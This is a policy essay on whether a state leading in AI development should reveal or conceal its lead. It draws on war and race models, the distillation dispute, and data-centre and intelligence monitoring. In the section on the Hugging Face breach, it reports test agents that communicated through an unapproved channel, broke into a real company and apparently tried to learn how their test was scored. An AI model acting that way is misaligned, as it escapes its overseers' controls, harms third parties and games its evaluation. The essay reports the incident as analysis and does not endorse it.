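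A state that has built nothing can still be attacked because a rival thinks it might have. This is the most direct challenge to the premise that rivals attack only what they know about. If the same is true of AI, hiding protects a leader only until its rival starts to expect a secret project.

Two of Debs and Monteiro's assumptions fit AI poorly. American companies build better models mainly to make money, so fear of a preventive war may not stop them even if China can see all their progress. And attacking a nuclear-armed power is so dangerous that the threat may not be credible. Sabotage is less dangerous, so their reasoning applies better to a secret government project that rivals might sabotage than to commercial AI and open war.

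*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models how uncertainty about military strength arises between states. Two states begin with no private information, invest in military strength, and then bargain in a crisis. If bargaining fails, they fight, and each state's outcome depends on the strength of both. Across a large class of such models, states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

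In a rough example, Beijing cannot see how powerful Washington's military AI is. Beijing would make concessions if it were certain the AI was powerful, but Washington could then save money by building a weaker one. Beijing would expect this and concede less, which would give Washington a reason to build the powerful one after all. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so Beijing has to guess and will sometimes offer too little to a strong opponent.

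Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend heavily on secrecy and often disagree about the balance of power, as they do with AI. The result does not show that secrecy is wise for the two states together, since each acts in its own interest and both face the risk of war. It also assumes that states invest to prepare for a crisis, whereas AI companies invest mostly to serve customers.

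Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, view ambiguity more favourably. In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, learns whether the investment succeeded, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack it. Some big powers are doves or hawks, whose decision does not depend on what the inspectors find. Others are opportunists, who attack a country they know to be unarmed but leave an armed one alone unless they think its leader is reckless.

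If the small power always reveals whether it is armed, it is exposed to opportunists when it is not, which gives it a strong reason to arm. If it never reveals this, doubt protects it whether or not it has weapons, so it has less need to build them. Ambiguity can therefore make both countries better off, but it can also lead some opportunists to mistakenly attack a country that is armed.

Doubt about whether a country is armed can protect it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an opportunist would gain 0.20 by attacking an unarmed country, and that its payoff would be 0.50 lower if the country were armed. If it left the weapons in the hands of a reckless leader, it would lose 0.80. It would lose nothing by leaving them with a normal leader, and one leader in ten is reckless. The opportunist holds back once it thinks the chance that the country is armed is above about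 48%. An unarmed country that keeps the opportunist's estimate above that level is as safe from it as an armed one.

Unravelling does not have to happen in this model. A country that has weapons might want to reveal them as a deterrent, but the big power may conclude that only a reckless leader would do so. With the same numbers, an opportunist that is certain the leader is reckless loses 0.30 by attacking and 0.80 by waiting, so it attacks. Fear of seeming reckless can keep even a well-armed country silent.

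Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he seems to have chosen ambiguity both times. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. The ambiguity may have deterred some enemies, but it gave the most powerful one, the United States, a reason to invade in 2003, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict.

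The two theories differ mainly in what the attacker fears. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist preys on weakness and hesitates when the other side might be strong, while Debs and Monteiro's attacker fears growing strength and strikes when the other side might be gaining it. A Chinese government worried about an American superintelligence project would be closer to the second. Baliga and Sjöström's model may suit the follower better than the leader, because China could gain some protection by keeping Washington unsure what Chinese laboratories were holding back. Even then, AI has no inspectors who never make mistakes.

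A state may face both kinds of attacker at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a country with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack preemptively if it were developing a strong military. Ambiguity can be the best policy for such a country, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is, since an adversary with good intelligence can see through it. For an AI leader, both dangers might come from the same country. China could be tempted to move against Taiwan if American AI looked weak and to sabotage American AI projects if it looked strong.

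Uncertainty about future power can also make a rival less likely to attack. Theories of the commitment problem usually assume that states see a shift in power coming. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that they have to estimate it from both sides' past and present capabilities. The commitment problem still causes wars under this assumption, but fewer than older theories predict. For AI, this favours hiding progress as long as the rival bases its estimate on the AI models it can see. If the rival extrapolates from the recent pace of progress instead, hiding the latest model will change its estimate very little, and a rival that expects surprises, as Kuiken does, may assume the worst.

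### If the rival finds out

The third premise is that a leader whose secret comes out is no worse off than one that was open from the start. This would be true if only the size of the lead mattered, since the rival learns it either way, but a rival that discovers the secret also learns that the leader was hiding it.

The rival in the earlier example has been promised a share of 0.30, would get 0.05 if the leader broke its word, and puts q at 0.80. If it is 60% sure that the leader will keep the promise, waiting is worth 0.26 and attacking is worth 0.25, so it waits. If it then discovers a hidden project and its confidence drops to 40%, waiting is worth only 0.22, so it attacks. If the leader had been open about the same models, the rival would have had no such discovery to lower its confidence and would have kept waiting.

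How much confidence drops depends on what the leader did. Governments expect each other to keep military secrets, so an undisclosed project might lower confidence only slightly. A project that the leader had denied, or that broke a promise to hold back, would lower it much more.

Secrecy gives the leader time, which may make up for the loss. If the leader used that time to protect its data centres and copy its models to safer places, the rival's chance of a successful attack might fall. In the example, a drop from 40% to just under 37% is enough to make the rival wait again. But the leader is also likely to be further ahead by the time the rival finds out. If the rival then puts q at 0.95, its chance of success has to fall below about 32% for it to wait.

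A lead discovered suddenly is also harder to manage than one the rival has watched grow. Powell found that fast shifts in power are the hardest to settle by bargaining, and even a lead that took years to build looks like a fast shift to a rival that learns of it all at once. The rival's leaders would have to decide what to do within weeks, with little idea of what else they had missed. The rival might also learn of the lead through a spy and keep the discovery secret. The leading state would then still believe it was safe and have no reason to offer the assurances that might have prevented an attack.

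## Whether disclosure makes the race faster or more reckless

Even if a rival never considers attacking, its developers may respond to news of a lead by spending more or shortening their safety tests. The leader's developers may do the same once they see how close the rival is. An accident with a very powerful AI system could harm every country, so a disclosure that speeds up the race might leave both sides worse off even without sabotage or war.

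### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

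A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that they gain little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the choices from which no team would gain by departing on its own. With n teams, these depend on what the teams know:

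- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ / (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses s = ∆ / e, where ∆ is its margin over the runner-up.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The last formula matters most for a state deciding what to reveal, and it follows from the runner-up's choice of whether to keep chasing. Suppose the leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own level at s − ∆ or slightly lower. Winning that way is worth s − ∆ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It stops chasing when s − ∆ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is no greater than ∆ / e. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to gamble. At full enmity (e = 1), a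 leader with a margin ∆ of 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one with a margin of 1 runs none.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk. If everyone knows everything and µ is at least e, the risk is

(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ / (e(n + 1)) + 1.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, this comes to 1/12 − 2/3 + 1, or about 42%. The same formulas give these risks for other values, which are again only illustrations:

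| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the model's parameters, but public knowledge is usually worse when enmity or skill is high. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is much more common than a field of weak teams.

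With two teams at full enmity and µ = 2, a leader that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, and one that also knows its rival's capability sets it at the difference between the two. A leader with a capability of 1.5 would therefore start with a safety level of 0.75. It would lower that to 0.1 if it learned that its rival was at 1.4, and raise it to 1 if it learned that the rival was at 0.5. Disclosure makes this leader more careful only if the rival has less than half its capability. The model doesn't measure capability in months, but a rival half a year behind, as China appears to be, seems closer to 1.4 than to 0.5.

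Some assumptions behind this result fit the real choice badly. The teams learn everything at once, whereas Washington could reveal its own progress without learning anything about Beijing's. Capabilities are fixed, so no team learns a technique from a rival. The teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, but the two governments may not. The highest score always wins, an assumption that later work dropped.

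### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but let luck affect the winner. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the older model. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins about 73% of the time if m is 2 and about 95% of the time if m is 6.

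In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to reduce safety drastically if they discover a narrow one. When m is low, luck plays a large part and cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals take more care. The two papers therefore agree about races that the best team is sure to win and disagree only about how common such races are.

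Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for something that works and high when they are improving a known design. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they were spending far more and hiding their work. This suggests that a state can share its progress more safely early in a race than near the end.

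AI may already be closer to the end in this respect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that developers can dependably improve their systems by training large neural networks with ever more data and computing power. If progress follows spending that reliably, m is high and the more pessimistic result applies. But the final steps to superintelligence might need ideas nobody has had yet.

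The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper are less convincing than the mathematics. They argue that the United States built missiles so fast after 1957 because it wrongly believed it was behind, and that it might not have done so if the Soviets had backed up their boasts of a lead with proof. But the Soviets had no lead to prove, and the United States had only about 40 long-range missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviets had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues also credit South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear weapons with preventing a race, but South Africa was so far behind the superpowers that they had little reason to race it.

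They also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes every state less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the others share the benefit. This assumption also fits AI better, since both countries release many models and an accident could come from either. In the older model, the runner-up's safety level is only 1 − e times the leader's, so it is zero at full enmity (e = 1). That does no harm if the runner-up never finishes its AI, but in practice it would probably finish a few months later.

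A follower that learns it is far behind may not give up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and co-authors found in earlier work that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile follower waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up. A leader that tries to calm a bitter rival by showing a large lead could therefore provoke it instead.

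### Whether a faster race would be a clearer one

Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and international politics, questions whether speed is the main danger. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which advanced AI is coming but nobody can tell how close anyone is. She expects full artificial general intelligence in 15 to 30 years and thinks reaching it sooner, in the open, would shorten that period. Such a system could also model how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. She thinks rivals would misread each other less often if they used similar forecasts.

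Kreps assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of computing. But a leading state has to decide whether to allow this. States that were this open could remove much of the uncertainty without speeding up, while a faster race would give secretive states less time to understand what their rivals were doing. Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays closed.

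Her historical example is also mixed evidence. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba partly to uncertainty between the superpowers from 1945 to 1962. But the Cuban crisis came a year after Gilpatric publicly described the American lead.

Brundage expects much faster progress than Kreps does, predicting that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also offers some evidence that competition already reduces care. Companies now allow days or weeks for outside testing, when they sometimes used to hold models back for many months. He attributes only part of this change to more experience with testing. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do, which gives each company a reason to watch how careful its rivals are, as well as how capable.

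States should probably distinguish between telling rivals how strong their AI is and telling them how dangerous it is. In a RAND model of an AI race, developers keep having reasons to accelerate until states share knowledge of the risks and can use it to coordinate. A demonstration that convinces a rival of the AI's strength but not of the risk of accidents may only make the rival hurry.

### Three ways to help a rival catch up

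The race models treat capability as fixed, but disclosure can also make the follower more capable. The follower can gain from proof that something is possible, from a leaked method, or from copying a released model. In the older model, if disclosure helps the follower halve a margin of 0.6, a leader at full enmity reduces its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3.

Proof that something is possible helps a rival decide where to spend. Suppose a programme would cost $10 billion and earn $30 billion if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a 25% chance expects to lose money. If a competitor shows that it works, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 80% and expect a profit, though it would still have to discover the method. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October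 1957. The first American satellite went up less than four months later. Sputnik taught American engineers little, since they were already building a satellite, but it made the programme more urgent for their government. Proof can also discourage a rival that sees it is too far behind to win.

A method can leak through a scientific paper, an engineer who changes jobs, a remark about which experiment failed, or theft by spies. It helps a rival most when the rival has the computing power to use it, so a country short of advanced chips may gain less from a published technique than a well-equipped competitor would. Similarly, papers on fission were useful mainly to governments that later had the means to separate uranium.

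Outsiders can copy from a released model by distillation without understanding the developer's method or having its consent. Companies that sell access to their models routinely face this problem. A leader can announce a result without making such copying possible if it doesn't let outsiders use the model.

### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers in more detail than officials had before. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that these firms had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly used resellers known as "transfer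 stations", which hid where the requests came from, and spread the work across pools of premium accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.ai had allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also accepts that distillation can be legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to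 make smaller and cheaper ones. The company objects that competitors used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude without permission.

The evidence that large-scale copying took place is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. Anthropic's figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), attribute more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba from May to July 2026, more than 23 million to Moonshot AI, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic competes with the accused firms, and its figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved their models. EconoTimes notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

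The agencies claim that distillation significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, and is the core of the firms' strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which still leaves a role for engineering. Distillation can't replace the computing power and skill needed to train a large model on another model's answers.

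American officials disagree about how much copying achieves. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said copying let foreign firms release models that only "appear to match" American ones. On the day of the September accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, though CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that he also threatened sanctions. But a follower that stays close leaves the leader less room for caution, even if it never gets ahead.

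The companies' attempts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. In October Anthropic said that early results showed its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, the gap between American and Chinese models should now widen. But Washington tightened the rules on renting computing power at about the same time, so a wider gap alone wouldn't show which measure caused it. Researchers would need to compare firms that relied heavily on distillation with firms that didn't.

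### Bostrom's expectations about openness

Nick Bostrom, co-creator of the 2013 race model, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. But he thought that in the longer term, openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived, so that no developer could adopt safety measures that slowed it down without falling behind. He was more positive about openness on safety techniques and goals.

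His short-term expectation has held up fairly well. Open-weight models have spread widely because they are cheap and users can adapt them and run them on their own machines. But they also give anyone increasingly capable help with cyberattacks, which makes the balance of benefits and harms less clear than it was in 2017.

The race has only partly tightened as expected. Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of American ones, and Brundage's evidence on shorter testing fits the fear that close competition makes developers less cautious. But Epoch AI's figures show no steady narrowing since 2023, and the leading American companies have become less open about their methods. If the agencies are right, competitors stayed close partly by copying products that these companies sold while keeping the research behind them secret. Bostrom's categories don't fit this well, because selling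 access reveals both capability and some of the method.

His case for sharing safety techniques is harder to test, but the race model gives it some support. Suppose better techniques halve the speed a team gives up for a given level of safety. To overtake, the runner-up would then have to cut its safety level by 2∆ instead of ∆, so the leader could choose a safety level of 2∆ / e. With full enmity and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. In this simple version the leader would gain as much by keeping the techniques to itself. The reason to share them is that the runner-up may also finish a powerful system, and an accident in Beijing could harm Americans too.

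## Whether a national lead in AI can be kept secret

A state that wants to hide its lead in AI has to hide it from a rival that can watch data centres, follow chip purchases, talk to laboratory staff, run spies, read what companies publish and study accidents. The rival wants to learn whether a project exists, how capable its systems are, how developers built them, where the computers are and what the state intends to do. Satellite images may show where a data centre will be a year before it opens, but never show what runs inside. A spy may bring back the method used to build a system, but months late.

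### What data centres give away

The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computers at New Carlisle, a site that Amazon and Anthropic share, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

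Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers worked most of this out from public evidence. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of one county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, data centres have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

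To estimate a site's power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They can then estimate the number of chips from the power each chip and its server need. About 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, they first misidentified the type of cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

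According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and free satellite pictures show when builders start clearing the ground. A rival can therefore learn where a large site will be, and roughly how big, a year or more before anyone trains a model there. It can also buy much of this monitoring. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a commercial product from the research company SemiAnalysis that tracks 5,000 facilities worldwide.

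Outsiders know less about China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI judged that one building there was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured smudges on an August satellite image. But Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's data are Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, but people outside them don't know how much.

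Even a complete count of a site's chips would not show how good its models were, and it might not show who owned them. AI companies rent space from larger firms under arrangements that are often secret, and one site can run many jobs at once.

### Whether a state could hide a whole site

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can find most sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

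Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt figure is based on one researcher's test of a program that classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they can't rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

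Electricity records might not expose a secret AI data center. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce without a public grid.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Seawater would cool the chips and a cable could bring the power, but a large training run needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. They conclude that only a wealthy state willing to accept high costs and long delays could build such a site, and that satellites might still spot the construction.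 They consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

Even the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss would have only about a twelfth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a known site. Epoch puts the Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A leading state would usually do better to run its secret work in a known data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

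### Chip purchases

Chip orders can expose a project before its building is finished. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that a site of roughly one gigawatt could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) adds that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to answer users' requests and has no current plan to train models on them. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. If the reports are right, outsiders learned the site's location, size and purpose more than a year before it was due to open. People familiar with the plan revealed the purpose, which photographs could not have shown.

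Sales figures also show how much computing power a country is adding. Epoch assumes that buyers put chips to use about three months after the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in an earlier count to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work would trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

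A buyer can avoid this trail by renting computing power from cloud companies instead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks in 2024, but Lawfare describes the effort as effectively dead.

### Staff and spies

People can reveal details of an AI project that can't be learned from its buildings and invoices. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them that colleagues jokingly called their own company "the leading Chinese AI lab" because they assumed that China was spying on everything they did. Most of the sources are unnamed, and Harris and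 Harris want the government to do more to secure AI research, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Some public cases support their conclusion. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers have targeted OpenAI's employees.

Harris and Harris also point out that American intelligence agencies don't spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do. They think Beijing may, at any given moment, know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. The government that is supposed to decide whether to reveal a lead could then be one of the last to learn of it. Washington has since sought early access to new models, which would help if companies hand over their best ones.

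The companies have reasons to tolerate weak security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he thought the company's leaders understood the danger and accepted it, because strict security would slow them down and the government would barely punish them for a theft. He admitted he was guessing. Harris and Harris say that most laboratories have improved their security somewhat, though not enough to stop a determined government.

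A well-placed spy could pass on all five kinds of fact, including the method. How long this takes depends on the spy's access, and the leading state may never find out, so it has to guess whether its secrets are still safe. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, explains that organizations systematically underestimate spying by their own staff because they treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is wrong. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years until 2023.

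Staff can also give away a lead without spying for anyone. They change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes go to journalists. More than two dozen people went to journalists before the November 2026 reports on unreleased models. Harris and Harris call Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to what is coming next. Leaks happen in China too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models.

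### Published results and investors

Companies reveal a model's capabilities when they publish test results or release the model. They can wait months after finishing a model to do either, so they control when rivals learn what it can do. A company may also show part of what an unreleased model can do, as OpenAI did by publishing mathematical proofs from one.

AI companies find it hard to stay silent about their progress for long because they need investors. Epoch puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, which would put the cost of New Carlisle at about $39 billion. In June 2026 it projected that five of the largest American technology companies would soon spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in. Companies that need outside money on this scale have to persuade lenders and shareholders that their products are improving.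 They also volunteer details of their sites. Crusoe, a developer of the Abilene data centre, published the site's power capacity and number of chips, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites on X.

A government could fund a secret project itself so that the project wouldn't depend on investors. But companies that have made promises to their investors already employ the best researchers and own most of the chips. Competitors and journalists would notice if one of these companies suddenly stopped announcing new models.

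### The Hugging Face breach

An accident can reveal what a developer has kept secret. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

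Anyone who read these reports learned that OpenAI, a leading American company, had unreleased agents that could work together in large numbers and break into a real company. Foreign governments had this information within about six weeks, though OpenAI had never planned to demonstrate these abilities. They learned much less about how OpenAI had built the agents, and one attack doesn't show how often such agents would succeed elsewhere.

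OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret on its own, because the victim discovered and announced it before OpenAI knew whose agents were involved. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have had the evidence before Washington did. A state that hides a model's abilities relies on the model never using them where outsiders can see, and OpenAI's controls failed to ensure that.

### Arnold's objection to deterrence by sabotage

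The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that nations cannot observe each other's progress well enough for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work reliably. MAIM requires a state to know when to sabotage its rival's project. A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new design for AI models and let China gain a decisive advantage.

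Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, computing power and data centres are only rough measures of progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. He recalls that in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost far less to develop than the leading American models, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Research is spread over a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites. Finally, spying raises tension, because an agency that watches a rival's research can also steal it.

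False alarms can lead a rival to attack harmless leaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 leading states are close to a decisive advantage and the other 70 are harmless. The rival's spies raise an alarm about 24 of the 30 and a false alarm about 14 of the 70. After an alarm, the rival puts the chance that the leader is close at 24 in 38, or about 63%. This is above the 56% at which the rival in the earlier example attacked, so it attacks all 38, including the 14 harmless leaders. If better information cut the false alarms from 14 to 4, the rival would attack 10 fewer harmless leaders.

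Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they gave the RAND researchers, that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway, because that is their job, and that states can already see much of what their rivals are doing. Leading developers need data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They expect MAIM's inspections to reveal more. If a state refused demands for transparency and protected its project against limited sabotage, its rivals would take this as confirmation of hostile aims.

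Hendrycks and Khoja are right that giving up MAIM would not make a rival's progress any easier to see, and the invented example supports their case for inspections. But Arnold's objection still counts against the doctrine. A state that relies on sabotage has to decide when to act, so it needs to know what its rival is doing, while a state in an ordinary race can keep working without knowing. Seeing a rival's large data centres doesn't solve this problem, because they don't show how close the rival is to superintelligence. The inspections that would help most need the leader's consent, and a leader that wants to hide its progress won't give it.

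Arnold thinks China can track American progress more easily than the United States can track China's. American and allied laboratories are open and poorly protected, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to the state. American agencies do benefit from China's habit of publishing models. An American lead is therefore probably harder to hide than a Chinese one would be. Washington could be overestimating its lead while Beijing has a fairly accurate picture of it.

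### Security that lets a rival look in

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify another difficulty with deterrence by sabotage. Laboratories must be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but not so secure that rival governments can't monitor or sabotage them. Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would be stable. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development.

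A company cannot simply choose a level of security that only governments can get past. Some criminal groups are very skilled, spies can sell what they steal, and better defences against one group usually keep out some of the others as well. Harris and Harris want the United States to protect its most advanced AI research from China and to build secure data centres for it. If that succeeded, Beijing would know much less about American progress and, in the attack-or-wait model, might raise its estimate of the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A state that improves its security against theft could reduce this danger by showing selected facts to the rival government directly.

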